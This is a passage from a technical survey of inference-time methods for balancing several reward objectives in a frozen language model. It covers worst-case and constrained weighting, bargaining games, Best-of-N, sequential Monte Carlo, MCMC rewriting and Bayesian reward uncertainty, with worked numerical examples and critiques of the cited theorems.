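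A second test had five objectives: safety, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weights reduced safety while improving the others, whereas RMOD increased safety. For the test with up to ten objectives, Son and colleagues used ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations and the human values relevant to them. The model wrote a one-sentence comment on each situation, and a classifier estimated how far the comment supported values such as autonomy, the right to life and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights at every number of objectives, but both declined as the number grew. Adding an objective can lower the minimum reward for a given answer but never raise it, which explains some of the decline. When the researchers added the objectives in reverse order, the worst-case reward was lower from the start, so some of the ten values seem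 to be especially hard to satisfy.

Finding the weights takes little time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same search with fixed weights. The base model alone took 0.32 seconds, so most of the time goes to writing and scoring 16 candidates.

### Holding one objective to a limit

RMOD has no notion of "safe enough". If harmlessness has the lowest score, it keeps the weight even when every candidate is perfectly acceptable. An alternative is to set a limit and maximise helpfulness within it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do this with a method called LARA. It uses a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c that is higher for more harmful answers. The problem is to maximise

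expected r − β KL(π ‖ π_base), subject to expected c ≤ L,

where L is the limit. A Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 turns the constraint into a price on harm, and the target distribution becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − μ c(x, y))/β).

To find μ, LARA minimises the dual function

g(μ) = β · E_x[log Z_x(μ)] + μL,

where E_x averages over prompts and Z_x(μ) normalises the target for prompt x. The slope of g is L minus the expected cost under the target. Since g is convex, the expected cost can only fall as μ rises, and a binary search works. If the cost at some μ is above the limit, the search tries a larger μ, and if it is below, a smaller one.

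This is still a weighted sum. Dividing r − μc by 1 + μ gives weights of 1/(1 + μ) on r and μ/(1 + μ) on −c, and divides β by the same factor. A larger penalty μ on harm therefore shifts the balance towards safety and also strengthens the steering.

If the cost in the three-answer example is the negative of the harmlessness reward, and average harmlessness must be at least 0.5, the multiplier is 1.06 at β = 1.

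| Rule, β = 1 | A | B | C | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 | −0.80 |
| Equal weights | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 1.28 | −0.14 |
| Worst case | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Harmlessness at least 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.50 |

The limit keeps more helpfulness than the worst-case rule, but A still appears one time in six. The constraint applies to the average over answers and prompts, so a system can meet it by being very safe on most questions and harmful on a few. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the expected cost can miss rare, severe failures.

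### What the calibration guarantees

To estimate μ, Chittepu and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and generated 20 answers to each with the base model. They then resampled this data 10,000 times and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers, which errs on the side of safety. This took about two minutes.

They prove that the estimated multiplier is close to the true one with high probability, given enough prompts and answers per prompt. The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that the prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as those in use, and that the dual function is curved enough to have a clear minimum inside the search range. Its error bound contains the term

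(C · e^(2s) + ½ · C · e^(4s))/√K, with s = (R + ΛC)/β,

where R and C are the largest reward and cost in absolute value, Λ is the largest multiplier in the search and K is the number of answers per prompt. Even if R, C, Λ and β are all 1, this term is about 345 at K = 20, while the theorem requires an error below 0.5. Meeting that condition would take more than nine million answers per prompt. The theorem therefore shows that the estimate converges eventually, but it says nothing useful about 20 answers.

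The evidence for LARA is experimental. The experiments mostly used best-of-N with N = 20, which picks the answer with the highest r − μc. This choice does not depend on β, so it differs from sampling from the target, and even a perfect multiplier would not guarantee meeting the limit exactly. It still worked well in practice. For a version of Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model, the average costs were as follows.

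| Cost limit | Multiplier | Average cost obtained |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

A limit of −3 requires no penalty, because picking the most helpful of 20 answers already meets it. No multiplier can meet a limit of −5, because the frozen model does not write safe enough answers. These numbers have no absolute meaning, so Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model, which started from different average costs.

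Best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen, as scored by two existing reward models on 1,024 test prompts. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of constraint, did better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers were nearly the same with a multiplier of 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, since its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward models. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the multiplier mainly improves features that raise reward models' scores without affecting other judges' ratings.

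LARA offers only a heuristic for methods that steer token by token, because these methods do not sample from the target distribution over whole answers. They made Llama less helpful but also less harmful than it was without steering, as measured by the reward models.

### Bargaining between objectives

CAGE, the game proposed by Chen and colleagues, still takes weights from the user and is meant to settle conflicts between the objectives once the weights are set. It draws on the economics of common agency, in which several principals pay one agent to act in their interest. In CAGE, the objectives are the principals, the frozen model is the agent, and the payments are additions to the scores of candidate tokens.

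These incentives lie between zero and the objective's weighted reward, and τ plays the role of β. Each objective i sets its incentives y_i(v) to maximise

Σ_v π(v) · [α_i q_i(v) − y_i(v)],

where q_i(v) is its reward for token v and π is the resulting next-token distribution. In equilibrium, none can gain by changing its own incentives alone, and the total incentive is large enough, on average, to cover the KL penalty for leaving the base model.

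Incentives cannot be negative, so an objective can make a token less likely only by rewarding the alternatives. Halving a token's probability adds at least τ ln 2 to the average incentive, on top of the KL penalty. This penalizes ruling tokens out, which preserves variety but makes it harder to suppress a token that begins a dangerous answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium distribution and the total incentive on each token are unique if τ is positive and the base model gives every candidate some probability. In the proof, the equilibrium maximises a strictly concave function, which can have only one peak. That function multiplies the KL penalty by τ, but a later theorem in the paper, which describes what the equilibrium optimises, multiplies it by Jτ, where J is the number of objectives. With two objectives, that halves the strength of the steering. The factors differ because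 the later proof treats a term that depends on π as constant and drops it. Restoring the term brings the factor back to τ. Both functions have a single peak, so uniqueness holds with either factor.

A unique equilibrium is useful only if the algorithm finds it. In each round, the algorithm computes each objective's best incentives given the others' incentives from the previous round. Chen and colleagues prove that if this process converges, then to a first approximation, no small permitted change at the end point would improve any objective's payoff. They do not prove that it always converges.

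Their stability theorem says that small errors in the rewards or in the base probabilities cause proportionally small changes in the equilibrium. It assumes that such errors do not move any incentive onto or off its upper or lower limit, and that

τ > 2N²JR / [p(1 − (N − 1)p)].

N is the number of candidate tokens, R bounds the gap between an objective's weighted rewards and its incentives, and p is a lower bound on the equilibrium probability of every candidate. The experiments used N = 50, J = 2 and τ = 0.1. The numerator is then 10,000R and the denominator is at most 1/196, so τ would have to exceed 1.96 million times R. At τ = 0.1, the theorem applies only if R is below about 0.00000005, so the incentives would have to match the weighted rewards almost perfectly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system may be stable even when the condition isn't met. In a sensitivity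 test, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 gradually lowered the HV in the safety task from 271 to 219.

The large gain in the safety task also appeared when Chen and colleagues applied the game to a single trained PARM guide, where the HV rose from 102.64 to 176.60. In the task with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the HV rose from 1.60 to 2.26 for helpfulness against humour but fell from 1.81 to 1.53 for harmlessness against humour, so the game does not reliably protect harmlessness.

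CAGE uses GenARM's ARMs to compute q_i(v), the difference between an ARM's log-probability for a token and the base model's. It is therefore training-free only if the ARMs already exist, and each took 1.6 hours to train. CAGE took 67 seconds per prompt, compared with 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM, because it solves a new game at every token.

### Predicting the weights from the prompt

A question about chemistry homework and a question about making a weapon call for different weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. For each prompt in a preference dataset, they take the answer that people preferred, score it with every reward model and convert the scores into weights:

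w_i = exp(r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(r_j/T),

where T controls how unequal the weights are. The network learns to predict these weights. The reasoning is that people preferred the answer because it struck a good balance, so its scores should reveal what matters for that prompt. With T = 1, an answer that scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

However, an objective can score high without being important to the user. If a question is so hard that even the best answer scores poorly on truthfulness, the formula gives truthfulness a low weight, though a user might want a high one. The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. Adding one point to every helpfulness score raises the helpfulness weight in the example from 0.88 to 0.95. Using the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores would cancel the added point.

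The experiments used the predicted weights to fine-tune the language model, so they do not test the method on a frozen one. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o judges a model's answers against those of a reference model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 63.5% of comparisons when trained with predicted weights and 44.2% when trained with equal weights. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar test, the figures were 47.3% and 41.4%. The network could also supply the preference vector for a frozen model and its guides, but the gains may not carry over.

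Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem on the gap between each approach and the best possible policy. It gives a lower bound on the gap, which never vanishes for fixed weights but shrinks toward zero with more training data for predicted weights. They conclude that the gap for predicted weights also approaches zero. This does not follow, because a gap can stay large even when its lower bound goes to zero, so the proof would need an upper bound.

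### Updating the weights during the answer

The prompt cannot reveal that an answer has turned out friendly but far too long. The method in *MATO* looks at the text written so far and moves weight towards the objectives that it has neglected. It needs no trained reward models. Users describe each objective in words, such as "use concise language", and the reward for a token is

R_i = β log [π_base(token | prompt, description i) / π_base(token | prompt)].

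If adding the description makes a token twice as likely, its reward is β ln 2, or 0.69β. Before each new token, the program adds up these rewards over the answer so far and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ_i w_i R_i + ρ KL(w ‖ α),

where α contains the user's initial weights and ρ sets how firmly the method holds to them. This has the same form as the usual training objective with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution is

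w_i ∝ α_i · exp(−R_i/ρ).

Suppose the initial weights are equal and the accumulated rewards are 3 for friendliness and 1 for concision. With ρ = 2, the weights become 0.27 for friendliness and 0.73 for concision, and with ρ = 10 they become 0.45 and 0.55. Unlike RMOD, the method needs no repeated search for the weights. If an objective's initial weight is zero, it stays at zero.

Because the rewards are summed over tokens, the correction can grow with the length of the answer. Suppose one objective gains 0.02 more per token than another, and ρ = 2. After 100 tokens the gap is 2, and the lagging objective has 2.7 times the weight of the other. After 500 tokens the gap is 10, and it has 148 times the weight.

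The program uses the weights to combine the base model's predictions under the separate descriptions. It multiplies the result by the model's prediction under a prompt that lists all the descriptions, then amplifies the difference from the unprompted model. In the main test, each of 945 questions had four equally weighted preferences, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on each. With Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of the answers scored at least 3 on all four, compared with 66% when the preferences were simply written in the prompt and 34% when none were given. The average score on the lowest-scoring preference was 3.22, compared with 2.96 for prompting. With Qwen3 8B, 75% of the answers scored at least 3 on all four, only one percentage point more than with the best competing method, which also requires no training. So most of the improvement comes from telling the model what the user wants, and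 adjusting the weights adds a little more.

### Should the worst objective set the weights?

Worst-case weighting relies too much on the scores, because the arbitrary zero point of a reward determines which objective counts as the worst. The zero point does not matter when the weights are fixed. If we subtract 4 points from every helpfulness score in the three-answer example, helpfulness becomes the worst objective, all the weight moves to it, and the probability of the most harmful answer rises from 7% to 83%.

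An objective that no answer can satisfy causes a different failure. If a faulty reward model gives every answer −5, the worst-case weight all goes to that objective. Because every answer gets the same score, the target is the unchanged base model, and the other objectives have no effect.

Some results from Son and colleagues support this concern. In one comparison, they generated several complete answers and kept the one whose lowest reward was highest. According to GPT-4o, this beat the base model 54.2% of the time with 8 candidates but only 52.6% with 16. They blame over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward, where the search finds answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Choosing by helpfulness alone won 58.5% of the time with 16 candidates, even though answers were judged by the worse of their helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The reward models and GPT-4o probably often disagreed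 about which objective an answer met least well.

Defenders of the worst-case rule can reply that most of this is a calibration problem. In the test with five objectives, Son and colleagues rescaled the rewards by their mean and standard deviation on the base model's answers, which removes arbitrary constants. The worst objective is then the one that has improved least relative to what is typical for the base model. That definition is reasonable, but it isn't the only one possible, and rescaling doesn't correct a reward model that is wrong. *MATO* limits how far the weights can move by anchoring them to the user's, which contains the damage from a faulty objective but also weakens the protection for a critical one.

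They object to fixed weights because a critical objective can fail without the system adjusting, as safety did in the five-objective test. Giving that objective more weight can help. In the three-answer example, a fixed weight of about 0.77 on harmlessness raises its average to 0.5, but someone has to find that number, and it is specific to that prompt. Son and colleagues argue that weights tuned on one set of prompts may fail when users ask different questions. The same objection applies to LARA, whose multiplier comes from a calibration set and stays the same for every prompt, whereas RMOD chooses new weights for every block.

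An advantage of setting a limit is that calibration can reveal an impossible demand before anyone uses the system. In the Llama experiment, the search found no solution at −5, and the multiplier's jump to 17.37 at −4.5 was a clear warning. That multiplier gives safety about 95% of the weight, so a barely achievable limit lets one objective dominate almost as completely as the worst-case rule does. A limit with some room to spare seems the better choice for an objective such as safety, where people can say roughly what level is acceptable and check it on real answers. The worst-case rule makes more sense when several objectives matter about equally, their scores are comparable and nobody can name a threshold for any of them.

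## Generating text from the combined distribution

The rewards, the weights and β determine the target distribution, but a program still has to sample answers from it. Multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by the guide's and rescaling at every token does not, in general, produce the target distribution over whole answers.

### Why rescaling at every token changes the result

Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache, and a two-word answer can start with "Try" or "Ask". The base model and the guide both give each word a probability of 50%. After "Try", the base model gives "whisky" 90% and "rest" 10%, while the guide gives "whisky" 10% and "rest" 90%. After "Ask", both give "pharmacists" 90% and "friends" 10%.

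| Answer | Base model | Guide | Product | Rescaled over whole answers | Rescaled at each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try whisky | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Try rest | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Ask pharmacists | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Ask friends | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The models differ on which word is most likely after "Try", so the products for the second word add up to only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, compared with 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 after "Ask". Over whole answers, "Try" should therefore come first 18% of the time. The token-by-token program puts it first 50% of the time because it picks the first word without using these totals, then rescales the products for the second word to add up to 1. The exact next-token rule avoids this error by averaging over the possible completions.

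Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show the same effect in GPT-2. They combined its predictions after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", then scored 200 completions both ways. Rescaling at each token favoured generic endings such as "a great guy", while the product over whole answers favoured "Carl Sagan". GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer scores, but only 0.090 with the token-level scores.

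The size of the error depends on how well the guide predicts the future. With a perfect value function, the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-step extensions under the base model. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, define the Bellman error ε so that these two quantities never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. They prove that after T steps, no event's probability differs from its target probability by more than 2Tε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.2. With ε = 0.01 it is 2, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. An upper bound cannot show that guidance is too weak to help in that range, although Zhu and Lu conclude that it is. A more practical problem is that extra computation does not reduce the error, because the program writes only one answer and never corrects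 it.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N ranks N complete answers by their weighted reward, so it avoids scoring unfinished text. If the user changes the weights, the program can rerank the answers without generating new ones.

To see how far this moves the output from the base model, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

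KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because E[log u] is −1/N for the best of N. At N = 16, this gives about 1.84.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no single answer has a noticeable probability. If there are two equally likely answers, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. Something similar can happen when the base model gives the same stock refusal half the time. The formula is nearly exact when answers are long and varied. The paper shows that it overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. With N = 16 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 0.05.

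The distribution that best-of-N samples from changes with N. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, it resembles the usual target distribution with a β that depends on N. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, β is about 0.62σ at N = 16 and 0.32σ at N = 1,000. Adding candidates therefore lowers β and steers the output more strongly towards high reward, which is why a large N can lead to reward over-optimisation.

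Importance sampling has a fixed target distribution. It gives each of the N answers a weight of exp(r/β) and draws one in proportion to these weights. The distribution of the drawn answer converges to the target as N grows, but the number of answers needed grows exponentially with the target's KL divergence from the base model. If that divergence is 10, it takes on the order of e¹⁰, or 22,000, answers.

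Both methods can only return answers the base model has generated. If 1% of its answers meet all the user's preferences, 16 draws have a 15% chance of including at least one such answer, and 64 draws have a 47% chance.

RMOD chooses the best of K candidate blocks at a time, which uses samples more efficiently than Best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues report that block-wise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates. The divergences of successive blocks add up, so eight choices among 16 blocks can produce a KL divergence from the original model of as much as 8 × 1.84 = 14.7. Like Best-of-N, the method has no fixed target distribution. It also cannot return to a discarded block, so if a value function underrates a slow opening, the method never explores what could have followed.

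### Keeping several weighted drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) develops many partial answers in parallel and uses weights to correct their proportions. It needs an intermediate score, which estimates the average of exp(r/β) over the ways a partial answer might end. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with M empty answers, called particles, with equal weights.
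2. Extend each particle by a token or a block. The new text comes from a proposal distribution, which can be the base model or a guided version of it.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the new text's base probability divided by its proposal probability, and by the new intermediate score divided by the old one.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, draw M particles from the current set in proportion to their weights, allowing repeats, and make the weights equal again. This is resampling.
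5. When an answer is complete, replace its intermediate score with the actual exp(r/β). At the end, draw one answer in proportion to the weights.

In the headache example, suppose the token-by-token rule is the proposal and there are ten particles, five starting with "Try" and five with "Ask". After the second word, SMC multiplies each weight by the sum that rescaling removed, which is 0.18 for "Try" and 0.82 for "Ask". The total weight is then 0.9 for "Try" and 4.1 for "Ask", so the final draw starts with "Try" 18% of the time, as it should.

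The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how even the weights are. Here it is 7.1, so the ten particles are equivalent to about seven equally weighted ones. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90% of M, so they would resample here.

Over a whole answer, the intermediate scores cancel because each one multiplies the weight at one step and divides it at the next, leaving only the final reward. A crude intermediate score therefore makes SMC less efficient, but the output still converges to the target as the number of particles M grows. This fails if a prefix that could have led to a good answer gets a score of zero, because SMC then discards that prefix however many particles it uses. Adding particles also can't recover an answer that the proposal never produces.

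Resampling also reduces variety among the particles, because it copies the promising ones and drops others. After several rounds, all the particles may descend from one early prefix. If sixteen particles share the same first sentence, for example, further resampling can't change how the text begins.

The proposal makes a large difference. When Xefteri and colleagues asked for sentences with a particular grammatical structure, a well-chosen proposal raised GPT-2 Large's match score from 12 to 94 out of 100 without making the text less fluent.

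### Experiments with sequential Monte Carlo in 2026

Chan and colleagues used SMC to combine two language models, or one model under two prompts. This is close to guiding a base model with an ARM, since an ARM is itself a language model. They used ten particles and 100 examples per task. When Llama 3.1 8B alphabetized words, the better prompt alone was right 37.1% of the time, the average of the two prompts' distributions 37.5%, and their product 41.2%. Averaging two distributions over whole answers can never beat the better one, because its accuracy is the average of their accuracies. A product can do better if both models give some probability to the right answer but make different mistakes.

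The product does not always beat the better prompt. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B scored 84.8% with one prompt, 66.8% with the other, and 77.2% with their product. Only modest evidence suggests that correcting the token-level error improves accuracy. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the token-by-token product scored 26.2% and SMC, which corrects the error, scored 28.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested SMC with rewards, using 16 particles and blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and 64 for code. Their full method adds a revision step after resampling. The program rewrites the last block of low-scoring duplicates, samples two continuations of the old and new versions to estimate how each will turn out, and uses the estimates to decide whether to accept the change. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B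 solved on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8 | 32.9 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 | 60.9 |
| SMC with rewards | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| SMC with rewards and revision | 79.0 | 87.8 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 |

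Some of these comparisons give SMC an unfair advantage. When Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared methods at different computing budgets, Best-of-N ranked answers by the base model's probability and did not use the reward. GRPO had trained on mathematics, which puts it at a disadvantage on code. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a more specialised base model, GRPO scored slightly higher than SMC on MATH500 (78.5% against 78.2%). The reward for code came from running unit tests, which are much more reliable than a learned model of human preferences.

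The two versions of SMC used the same rewards, so comparing them is fairer. Across three base models, revision added 9 to 15 percentage points on HumanEval and 3 to 9 on MATH500, though it took extra computation. The weighting and revision steps target slightly different distributions, so the usual convergence proof does not apply to the combination.

### How accurate the guide has to be

Even when SMC converges to the target, it may need an impractical number of particles. Zhu and Lu prove that for methods that can only sample from the base model and score prefixes, the worst-case time to come reasonably close to the target grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For T = 300 steps, this is about 190 million if ε is 0.1 but only about 2 if ε is 1/300. The errors compound from step to step, so longer answers need a more accurate guide.

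If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, sampling stays efficient. Zhu and Lu show that SMC with the base model as the proposal comes within δ of the target if the number of particles is at least

L⁶ · T · (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ),

where L is the largest factor by which the intermediate score can change in one step. For ten blocks with L = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is about 5,500 particles. With ε = 0.1 it is about 550,000. The experiments above used 10 or 16, so this theorem cannot explain why they worked. It covers the worst case over all prefixes, and real tasks are probably much easier. The theory does give a reason to work in blocks, since a 500-token answer has 500 steps if SMC works token by token but only eight if it uses blocks of 64. However, the base model then has to write a good block without guidance.

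### Rewriting one answer repeatedly

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a complete answer and keeps changing it. The version that Faria and Smith developed, QAlign, repeats three steps:

1. Choose a position in the current answer, with every position equally likely.
2. Keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new answer with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · length_old/length_new). Otherwise keep the old one.

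The base model's probabilities cancel, so they do not appear in the rule. An ending that the base model is twice as likely to write should appear twice as often in the target, and the base model already proposes it twice as often. The length ratio corrects for each position being less likely to be picked in a longer answer. Suppose the current answer has 100 tokens and a reward of 1, and the new one has 120 tokens and a reward of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the program accepts the change with probability e⁻¹ × 100/120, or about 31%.

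With enough steps, the answers in the chain follow the target distribution for that prompt, but the beginning of an answer changes slowly. In a 500-token answer, a step replaces part of the first 20 tokens only 4% of the time, so the program takes 25 steps on average to propose a different opening, which it may then reject. The steps also have to run one after another, whereas Best-of-N can write all its answers in parallel.

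Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and took a majority vote over the answers in the chain. Averaged over five benchmarks, this was more accurate than majority voting with a DPO-tuned version of the model on the same generation budget. They tested QAlign with a single reward, but the acceptance rule works the same way with a weighted sum of rewards.

Zhu and Lu also analyse a version of the chain with better proposals, in which guided sampling writes a whole new answer and the program then accepts or rejects it. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes ten times as many particles in their bound for SMC, but only about twice as many steps with this chain. Their proof requires the number of candidates at each step to grow with T², which means on the order of 400 for an answer of 20 blocks.

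### Cutting the cost

Speculative sampling is a standard way to speed up generation. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, tune the draft model on human preferences and leave the large model frozen. The program accepts a draft token v with probability min(1, π_base(v)/π_S(v)), where π_S is the draft model before preference tuning. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to

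π_S,r(v) · max(0, π_base(v)/π_S(v) − 1),

where π_S,r is the tuned draft model. The aim is to sample from π_base · π_S,r/π_S, the same product as in the weak-to-strong variant of MOD, without a separate reward model.

Even if the draft model's tuning is perfect, this recovers the target exactly only when the products already sum to 1. Li and colleagues state that perfect tuning is sufficient. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The untuned draft model gives them 50% each, the tuned one 80% and 20%, and the base model 70% and 30%. The procedure outputs the first token 88% of the time, while rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives it 90%. The difference is small here, but it can add up over many tokens.

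With Llama 3 8B as the base model, the method took 10.7 seconds per answer and had an average reward of 6.14. Best-of-10 took 58.0 seconds and averaged 6.37, while the base model without guidance took 6.5 seconds and averaged 5.63. With two other base models, the method had a higher reward than Best-of-5, but these results may be unreliable because ordinary speculative sampling, which should reproduce the base model's distribution, had a reward 0.7 points above the base model's in one case and 1.2 points below it in the other.

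Another way to save computation is to intervene only where the base model is uncertain. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, measure the entropy of each next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, their method uses the reward model's gradient to estimate which token would raise the reward most and inserts that token. The base model then continues generating until the next uncertain position. The method tries a few versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward.

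In a safety test, the model had to recover from a harmful opening already placed in each answer. Llama 3.1 8B alone gave harmful answers 54.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% with Best-of-64 and 26.2% with the inserted tokens. Without the gradient, the same procedure gave harmful answers 38% of the time, so the choice of token matters. With the inserted tokens, the model also refused 3.6% of harmless questions, compared with 0.4% with Best-of-64. The method took 367 minutes for 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 1,293 for Best-of-64, but was slower on short dialogue answers (252 minutes against 201). It searches for high rewards and does not sample from the target distribution.

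### What access each method needs

The table lists the computation needed to generate an answer of T tokens. If there are several reward models, each requires the computation in the third column.

| Method | Work for the base model | Work for each guide | What the base model must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token reweighting | T tokens | One pass per token | Next-token probabilities |
| Best-of-N | N answers | N scores | Finished answers |
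| Block-wise selection | K × T tokens | K scores per block | Continuations of a given prefix |
| SMC | M × T tokens | M scores per step | Continuations, plus probabilities if the proposal is a guided model |
| QAlign | About half an answer per step | One score per step | Continuations of a given prefix |
| Preference-tuned draft model | One pass per group of draft tokens | Writes the draft | Next-token probabilities |
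| Gradient-guided insertion | Several versions of each segment | Scores and gradients | Next-token probabilities and continuations |

Token-by-token methods usually need both models to share a vocabulary. Chan and colleagues avoid this requirement by converting both models' predictions into probabilities for bytes, the units in which computers store text. Using bytes is much slower. On one task, SMC with ten particles took 76 to 155 seconds per example with bytes, compared with just under 5 seconds with a shared vocabulary. A reward model that scores text, as in Best-of-N or QAlign, can use any vocabulary.

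For a model that runs on a company's servers, the choice of method depends on what the interface allows. If it returns only finished text, Best-of-N and importance sampling still work. If it can also continue a partial answer, then block-wise selection, QAlign, and SMC with the base model as the proposal become possible. Faria and Smith note that QAlign could run through such an interface, though they tested it only on models with public weights. Some interfaces may report probabilities only for the most likely tokens. A guide can then reweight those tokens but can't raise the probability of any others.

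## Representing uncertainty in rewards and in users' preferences

The generation methods above treat each reward as a known number, although a reward model only estimates it from a limited set of comparisons. In this field, "Bayesian" can refer to a posterior over texts, over the reward model's parameters, or over what a particular user wants. The posterior over texts is the target distribution, with the base model as its prior. More data reduces uncertainty about the parameters and the user's preferences, but it need not narrow the target distribution, because that distribution does not describe beliefs.

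### Uncertainty does not imply caution

Suppose answer A has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and answer B has a mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The base model assigns both answers the same probability, and β = 1. A cautious rule might subtract one standard deviation from each mean, which leaves 0.5 for A and 1.3 for B, so B ranks higher.

Bayes' rule points the other way. When we read the target as a posterior, exp(r/β) stands for the probability that an answer is "optimal". If r is uncertain, that probability is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible values of r. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s,

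log E[exp(r/β)] = m/β + s²/(2β²).

This gives 2 + 1.125 = 3.125 for A and 1.5 + 0.02 = 1.52 for B. A therefore gets 83% of the probability, compared with 62% if we use only the means. The exponential gives so much weight to A's chance of being excellent that its chance of being poor hardly matters. Also, exp(r) is not a true probability here, because a Gaussian reward has no upper limit and exp(r) can therefore exceed 1.

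The result changes if a different quantity is averaged. The usual training objective depends only on the expected reward, so it ignores the standard deviations and gives A 62%. Wang and colleagues instead define a good answer as one that people would prefer to a reference answer. If the reference answer has a reward of 0, the average probability of being good is 81.0% for A and 81.6% for B, so B is slightly ahead. The beliefs about the two rewards are the same in all these cases, so caution is an added choice about how to value risk and does not follow from Bayes' rule alone.

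### Uncertainty from the adapter weights

An early way to get such standard deviations was the Laplace approximation, which Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied to a reward model after ordinary training with a LoRA adapter. The prior on the adapter weights is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights, and the approximation then fits a parabola to the log posterior around that peak. The exponential of such a parabola is a Gaussian, with covariance

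Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹,

where H is the curvature of the training loss at the peak, summed over the training pairs, and I is the identity matrix. The more sharply the loss rises when a weight changes, the more precisely the data determines that weight.

Yang and colleagues convert uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about rewards by treating the reward as a linear function of the weights near the peak. If g is the gradient of an answer's reward with respect to the weights, the reward has variance gᵀΣg. Suppose there is one weight and H + λ = 4, so the weight's variance is 1/4 = 0.25. If raising the weight by one unit changes A's reward by 3 and B's by 0.4, the variances of the rewards are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Their square roots are the standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.2 in the example above.

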